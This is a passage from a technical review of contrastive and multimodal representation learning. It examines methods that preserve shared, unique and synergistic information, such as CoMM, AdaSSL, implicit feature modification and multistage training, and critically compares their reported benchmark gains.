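*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to split each view's vector into a shared and a private part, using small networks trained on top of frozen pretrained encoders. Training pulls the shared parts of an item's views towards their average and pushes the averages for different items apart. It then reconstructs each pretrained vector, first from this average alone and then with the private part added, so the private part has to supply only what the average lacks. The method needs no augmentations.

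They prove that the shared part recovers the shared factors as a block, in the same sense as Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem and for any number of data types. Both proofs assume that the shared factors are identical in all views. A caption that says "reddish" where the photograph shows an exact shade violates this assumption.

The guarantee covers only the shared part. The private part cannot recover anything that the frozen encoders have already discarded. Vo and colleagues assume that these encoders preserved most of the relevant information, but this is uncertain if the encoders come from a model such as CLIP.

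Vo and colleagues measured how well the two parts stay separate, and their method balanced keeping information against preventing leakage as well as or better than earlier methods. When they used the shared part to search for a picture's caption, it retrieved misleading captions 2.5 to 3.4 times less often than CLIP with retrained projection heads. This shows a gain in robustness but doesn't measure synergy, so the method's results can't be ranked against those of InfMasking or SynCo.

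### Gains on real data

Dufumier and colleagues compared CoMM with earlier methods on existing paired datasets. The table gives linear-probe accuracy (%) on four yes-or-no questions. "Matching plus own copies" also matches each view to augmented copies of itself.

| Task | Plain matching | Matching plus own copies | FactorCL | CoMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease group, from hospital records | 66.7 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
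| Positive or negative mood, from video and text | 47.8 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Humour, from video and text | 50.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Sarcasm, from video and text | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 63.9 |

CoMM is clearly ahead on the three video tasks, by 16 points on mood. The earlier methods did about as badly as guessing on mood, so a linear classifier could use almost nothing in their representations. The table can't show whether CoMM's gain comes from unique or synergistic information, or only from learning each view's features properly. Shared information could be enough for mood. When Liang and colleagues trained a version of FactorCL with labels, its shared part alone reached 70.1%, compared with 70.7% for all its parts together.

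On the hospital records, by contrast, the version trained with labels reached 76.8% with all its parts but only 63.8% with the shared part alone, so information outside the shared part evidently matters. No method trained without labels did better than 67.3%. The methods meant to preserve unique information therefore made almost no difference on the task with the best evidence that this information is needed.

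The gain was clearer on a robotics task, which was to predict the position of a robot's hand from camera images and force readings. The squared error (in units of 10⁻⁴) was 33.1 with plain matching, 7.6 when each view was also matched with its own copies, and 4.6 with CoMM. Most of the improvement came from keeping each view's own information, which the second method also does.

Results on film genres suggest the same. The task is to predict a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary, scored by F1 averaged over genres. CLIP as released scored 50.9. After further training to match posters with plots, it scored only 44.9, as expected if matching removes information found in only one of them. CoMM, built on CLIP's encoders, scored 54.6. Removing the step meant to capture synergy, which matches two fused vectors, lowered its score only to 53.4.

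Later papers report further gains. Wen and colleagues' masking gave the best results to date on seven benchmarks. In an extended version, also titled *InfMasking*, Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026) report higher estimates of synergy in the representations learned from real data. These estimates are more direct evidence than accuracy, though they depend on how the estimator defines redundancy. Yarici and AlRegib write that SynCo "outperforms or matches" earlier methods, so its gain on the synthetic test doesn't always carry over. Choi and Kwak instead split each view's representation among many small subnetworks and let each task select from them. On four benchmarks, accuracy was highest after they removed an intermediate share of the connections to these subnetworks, which suggests that keeping everything can also reduce accuracy.

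The broadest application so far is *UrbanFusion* (Mühlematter, Che and colleagues, 2026), which combines street photographs, satellite images, maps, and lists of nearby shops and services for places in 56 cities. Training hides a random subset of the data types at each place, matches the hidden subset's fused vector to that of the remaining types, and reconstructs the features of every type from each vector. Reconstruction rewards the network for keeping information that only one type contains. The model generally did better than earlier ones across 41 tasks, including predicting house prices and energy use. Most of those earlier models had learned from only one or two of the data types, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the training method from that of the additional data.

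## Which changes to training keep more of the information, and at what price?

With a single kind of data, such as photographs, researchers have tried to keep more information by changing the loss, the training pairs or the number of encoders. Some methods are meant to preserve information that the two views don't share, and others to preserve shared features that the encoder would otherwise suppress. These methods may lower accuracy on a feature the encoder already represented well, require more computation, or require researchers to know in advance which features matter.

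### Rewarding the encoder for keeping its input

Training without labels can't single out the unshared information that a label needs. Wang and colleagues therefore reward the encoder for keeping any information about its input, with a weight λ:

maximise I(z1;z2) + λ·I(z1;v1) + λ·I(z2;v2)

One way to keep more information about the input is to train an extra network to rebuild each view from its representation, adding the squared error of the rebuilt pixels to the loss. Another is to add random noise of a fixed size to the representations and push those of different items apart. Because the noise stays the same, representations that spread more widely hold more information about their inputs. The second method needs no extra network, but it closely resembles the uniformity term already in InfoNCE.

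They tried both versions on SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins, training small networks on CIFAR-10. The figures are linear-probe accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 and on flower species, which the encoders had not trained on.

| Base method | CIFAR-10, plain | With rebuilding | With spreading | Flowers, plain | With rebuilding | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 42.8 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
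| BYOL | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 40.9 | 48.8 | 54.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 41.4 |

Accuracy on the training dataset barely changed, while accuracy on flowers rose by 3 to 13 points. This fits the idea that the encoders had dropped unshared information that only the flower task needed. But rebuilding an image also encourages the encoder to keep shared features that it had suppressed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The same terms also helped a network trained on CIFAR-10's labels instead of by matching views. Its accuracy on flowers rose from 46.1% to 49.1% with the rebuilding term and to 53.2% with the spreading term.

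The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on ImageNet. Rebuilding raised SimCLR's accuracy on flowers from 93.5% to 94.5%, on bird species from 36.5% to 37.4% and on ImageNet itself from 61.0% to 61.6%. The gain on flowers was small partly because SimCLR already made few errors there. Rebuilding removed 16% of those errors, compared with 20% in the small network. This doesn't explain the small gain on bird species, where accuracy was low to begin with.

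Too much extra information also lowers accuracy. As λ increased from 0.001 to 10, accuracy rose and then fell. The proposed explanation is that noise enters the representation along with the useful features.

### Removing the unshared information instead

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, recommend the reverse. They treat the unshared information as superfluous and subtract it:

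maximise I(z1;z2) − λ·I(z1;v1|v2) − λ·I(z2;v2|v1)

The first subtracted term equals I(z1;v1) − I(z1;v2), and the second has the same form. Subtracting them therefore penalises all the information a representation contains about its own view and rewards the information it contains about the other view. Yu and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.01 and the reward, which they compute by reconstructing images, a weight of 0.1. They chose separate weights so that the representations could keep some information that the two views don't share.

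They also tried each part alone. The figures are again accuracies in percent after training on CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Flowers | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.7 | 29.5 | 42.8 | 8.9 |
| Penalty only | 86.3 | 32.7 | 50.2 | 9.9 |
| Rebuilding only | 86.5 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 11.9 |
| Both | 86.4 | 34.9 | 53.8 | 12.2 |

Rebuilding alone provides 10.4 of the 11.0 points gained on flowers, so most of the improvement comes from the part that resembles Wang and colleagues' method. The resemblance may be closer than the formula implies, because the formula rebuilds each view from the other view's representation, while the algorithm printed in the paper rebuilds each view from its own. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the rebuilding reward raises I(z1;v1), the same term that Wang and colleagues maximise, and has ten times the weight of the penalty.

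The penalty as printed may also remove very little information. It applies to the outputs of two side networks that feed into nothing else, so these networks can satisfy it by always giving the same output, whatever the representation contains. This leaves the 7-point gain from the penalty alone unexplained and makes the experiments poor evidence that removing unshared information helps.

The two recommendations conflict less in theory than they seem to. The unshared information in z1 has two parts:

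I(z1;v1|v2) = I(z1;Y|v2) + I(z1;v1|v2,Y)

The first part helps to predict the label and the second is surplus. In the coloured-shapes example, keeping the colour adds one bit to the first part if the label is colour, or to the second if the label is shape. Someone who knows that the label depends only on shape should remove the colour, but someone who doesn't know the label risks losing information about it by doing so.

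Yu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they halved the weight on the penalty and made the weight on reconstruction five times larger. Average accuracy on the other datasets rose steadily with longer training, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not improve as much.

### Giving the changes a place of their own

A representation can also keep a feature that changes between views if the loss doesn't require that feature to match. Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this with several output spaces on a shared backbone. One space is trained to ignore every augmentation. Each of the others is trained on pairs that share the setting of one augmentation. For example, a space trained on pairs with the same recolouring can keep colour while ignoring the crop. The method needs an extra view for each augmentation whose information it keeps, and someone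 has to choose these augmentations beforehand.

Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, object that such methods fail when nobody knows what makes the views differ. Two photographs of the same person, for example, may differ in expression, lighting and hairstyle. Their method, AdaSSL, lets the network work out the difference for itself. A small network looks at the outputs for both views and produces a short vector r. Another uses r to edit z1, and InfoNCE then compares the edited z1 with z2. The method relies on the identity

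I(z1;z2) = I(z1,r;z2) − I(r;z2|z1)

The first term on the right is what z1 and r together reveal about z2, and the second is what r adds to z1.

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose that the encoder keeps both shape and colour, and that r gives the colour of view 2. Then z1 and r together determine all 3 bits of z2, and r supplies one of them, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. An encoder that keeps only the shape and leaves r unused also scores 2. Without r, cosine similarity would favour dropping the colour. AdaSSL removes that pressure, but it rewards keeping the colour only when the second term has a weight β below 1. With β = 0.5, keeping the colour scores 2.5 and dropping it scores 2.

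If β is too low, r could copy z2, since r depends on both views. The training objective would then no longer reward the encoder for extracting information from view 1. AdaSSL limits this in one of two ways. One version trains another network to predict r from view 1 alone and penalises departures from that prediction. The other penalises the number of nonzero entries in r.

Even a short r can record the wrong difference between the views. If it records how the augmentations changed the brightness, the encoder can match views by brightness and ignore the face. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute r from a third view, which shows the same content as view 2 but has freshly drawn augmentations. They tested this on celebrity photographs, using pairs of photographs of the same person, and measured the F1 score of a linear classifier that predicted 40 facial attributes from the backbone's features.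 The score was 0.578 for plain InfoNCE, 0.587 for the first version of AdaSSL without the third view, and 0.601 with it.

Much of the benefit can come from the choice of training pairs. On computer-generated images of teapots with ten varying factors, such as position and hue, plain InfoNCE with ordinary augmentations gave a linear R² of 0.34. Using pairs that differed in only a few factors raised this to 0.82, and AdaSSL raised it to 0.93 at best.

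A test on videos of moving digits, with BYOL as the base method, shows where AdaSSL makes a difference. The digits changed velocity at random between the two clips of each pair.

| | Digit accuracy (%), BYOL | With AdaSSL | Velocity R², BYOL | With AdaSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From h | 90.4 | 93.8 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| From z | 87.1 | 91.3 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The gain in velocity information is large in z and small in h, because BYOL's backbone had already kept most of that information. Neither feature got worse. The version that counts nonzero entries was less reliable. Combined with BYOL on the celebrity photographs, it lowered the F1 score from 0.561 to 0.533, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training that used too few of r's entries.

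### Making the matching task harder

To reduce feature suppression, Robinson and colleagues change the encoder's outputs instead of the images. Their method, implicit feature modification, moves the partner's output a small step ε away from the anchor and every negative the same distance towards it. These steps raise the loss fastest, so they weaken whichever features the encoder currently uses to tell the items apart. The positive similarity falls by ε and every negative similarity rises by ε. In the earlier three-candidate example with τ = 0.5, a step of 0.1 changes the similarities from 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 to 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, and the loss rises from 0.27 to 0.38. Training uses the average of the ordinary and modified losses. The change takes two lines of code and adds no computation.

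On Trifeature, a dataset of images with controlled colour, shape and texture, the method improved linear readout of all three features at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Lowering the temperature or emphasising hard negatives had improved readout of some features but worsened it for others.

Why the method works is less clear than its motivation suggests. It multiplies every negative's term in the loss, relative to the positive's, by the same factor, e^(2ε/τ), so the modified loss acts as if there were more negatives. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 at τ = 0.5 and 55 at τ = 0.05. As the number of negatives grows, the difference between the modified and ordinary losses approaches a constant, 2ε/τ. In that limit, both losses have the same best encoders, including the ones that suppress a feature, so the tie that Robinson and colleagues proved for the ordinary loss remains. Any benefit must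 come from training with finitely many negatives.

In eight comparisons across image datasets, Robinson and colleagues found an average accuracy of 76.0% with the modified loss alone and 75.9% with the ordinary loss. The average of the two losses gave higher accuracy than either alone. This is harder to explain, but they suggest that the two losses lead the model to learn complementary features.

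The gains outside Trifeature were modest. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo-v2, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the R² for one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.566 to 0.615. But the step size that was best for this measure lowered the share of emphysema grades predicted to within one class from 81.8% to 80.6%. A larger step raised that share to 82.9% but lost most of the gain in R².

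### Filling in missing patches

Li and colleagues add a task that an encoder can't solve with one dominant feature. Their method, predictive contrastive learning, hides random patches of an image and trains a decoder to fill them in from the encoder's output. If the encoder ignores a digit in the picture, the decoder fills in the digit's pixels wrongly. They train on this task alone first and then combine it with the contrastive task, because this order worked better.

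They tested the method on digits over photographed backgrounds and on faces. The table compares it with the best of four methods (SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and contrastive predictive coding) and with a network trained on the labels being predicted. Figures are percent accuracies from frozen encoders.

| Feature | Best of four | Predictive contrastive learning | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 15.8 | 88.3 | 96.1 |
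| Background | 49.0 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Gender | 78.6 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Age | 44.5 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| Ethnicity | 62.3 | 61.2 | 69.4 |

The suppressed features gained much more than the dominant ones lost. The losses were 2.5 points on backgrounds and 1.1 on ethnicity, a good trade for anyone who needs all the features. Doubling SimCLR's output from 512 numbers to 1,024 left the result for the digit at about 16%.

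The squared pixel error counts every pixel equally, so it gives little weight to a feature that occupies few pixels or changes them only slightly. Farndale and colleagues similarly object that rebuilding an image teaches an encoder redundant details such as exact positions and colours. Filling in patches alone is a poor substitute for contrastive training, reaching 43.7% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 67.9% for SimCLR.

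### Training in stages or in parts

Another approach is to train several encoders, because each one learns a biased selection of features. *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan et al., 2024) first trains an encoder in the ordinary way and clusters its outputs. It then trains another encoder, drawing each anchor's negatives only from the anchor's own cluster. If the first encoder grouped the images by colour, these negatives share the anchor's colour, so the new encoder has to use other features to tell them apart. After several such stages, the method concatenates the outputs of all the encoders into one vector.

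Joining the encoders' outputs is essential because, by Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, an encoder whose negatives always share the anchor's colour tends to lose information about colour. The joined vector still contains the first encoder's output, so with enough labelled examples a linear classifier can predict the features learned first at least as well as it could from that output alone. With few examples, the longer vector may make the classifier less accurate.

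Each stage adds computation, because every later use of the representation has to run all the encoders. Batch size also limits the number of stages, since each group of images must be large enough to fill a training batch. With 50,000 images and batches of 256, there can be at most 195 groups, which allows three rounds of clustering with five clusters each.

Farndale and colleagues instead divide each microscope image into its channels in their "divide and conquer" method, whose results on T cells appear above. A separate network processes each channel, while the encoder processes the whole image. The method splits the encoder's output into chunks, one per channel, and training matches each chunk to the output of that channel's network. The separate networks are needed only during training.

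The separate chunks matter. When training matched every channel to the whole output instead, a feature visible in only one channel had no counterpart in the others, so matching pushed the encoder to drop it. With SimCLR's loss, the version without chunks identified 68.9% of T-cell subtypes and 84.1% of the main cell types, against 84.7% and 89.5% with separate chunks. With VICReg's loss, it did worse than plain VICReg on both tasks, while separate chunks did better on both. The method therefore improved accuracy on the subtypes, the harder task, with almost no loss on the main types, but it works only if someone can divide the image in a way that separates the features.

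### Do the gains survive a strong baseline?

Gains tend to be smaller when the baseline is already strong. The next table compares a weaker baseline with a stronger one on the same task. Pose scores are the percentage of body points located correctly, and face scores are F1.

| Method and task | Weaker baseline | With method | Stronger baseline | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in patches, ImageNet (%) | 59.0 (crops only) | 64.1 | 71.1 (all augmentations) | 71.0 |
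| Filling in patches, body pose (%) | 61.4 (frozen) | 65.1 | 87.2 (fine-tuned) | 87.8 |
| AdaSSL, faces | 0.547 (weak augmentations) | 0.578 | 0.597 (strong augmentations, ordinary pairs) | 0.601 |

Training the model to fill in missing patches adds nothing when researchers have already found good augmentations, as on ImageNet. It is more useful when they haven't found good ones or can't, as with faces whose age, gender and ethnicity all matter.

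The choice of base method can matter more than the remedy. *Learning the Unlearned* reports results for CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit stored in a fourth channel. A linear probe on SimCLR's representation identified the photographed object 10% of the time, no better than guessing. With MoCo-v2 the figure was 77%, and the digit was still recognised 98% of the time. A remedy that greatly improves on SimCLR with such data may therefore do little better than another standard method.

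Tuning makes it harder to judge how these methods would do on an unforeseen task. Yu and colleagues adjusted their weights by hand, which they list as a limitation, and Zhang and colleagues chose among AdaSSL models with a probe trained on labels. Implicit feature modification is less sensitive to tuning, since every step size that Robinson and colleagues tried up to 0.2 improved accuracy on all their image classification datasets. Wang and colleagues' gains were largest on datasets the encoder had never seen, which is encouraging, but most of those encoders were small networks trained on small images.

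Few of these experiments come close to the scale now used in practice. The largest that train an encoder from scratch use a ResNet-50 and about a million images, whereas the Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that AdaSSL has not been tested with vision transformers or web-scale data. At that scale, taking features from an intermediate layer, as with the Perception Encoder, may be a simpler remedy, since it requires no change to training.

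Multistage training has been tried on one large model, OpenAI's released version of CLIP. It raised average accuracy from 20.0% to 32.6% on a benchmark of visual details that CLIP often confuses, such as which way an animal faces. The scores for the nine kinds of detail are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 test items for each kind and 135 in total. If so, the gain is 17 items, and the threefold improvement that the paper reports for some details could be a rise from one item to three.

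More data doesn't necessarily fix suppression either. Tonmoy's audio model got better at recognising emotion because its clips or captions changed, not because its training set grew.
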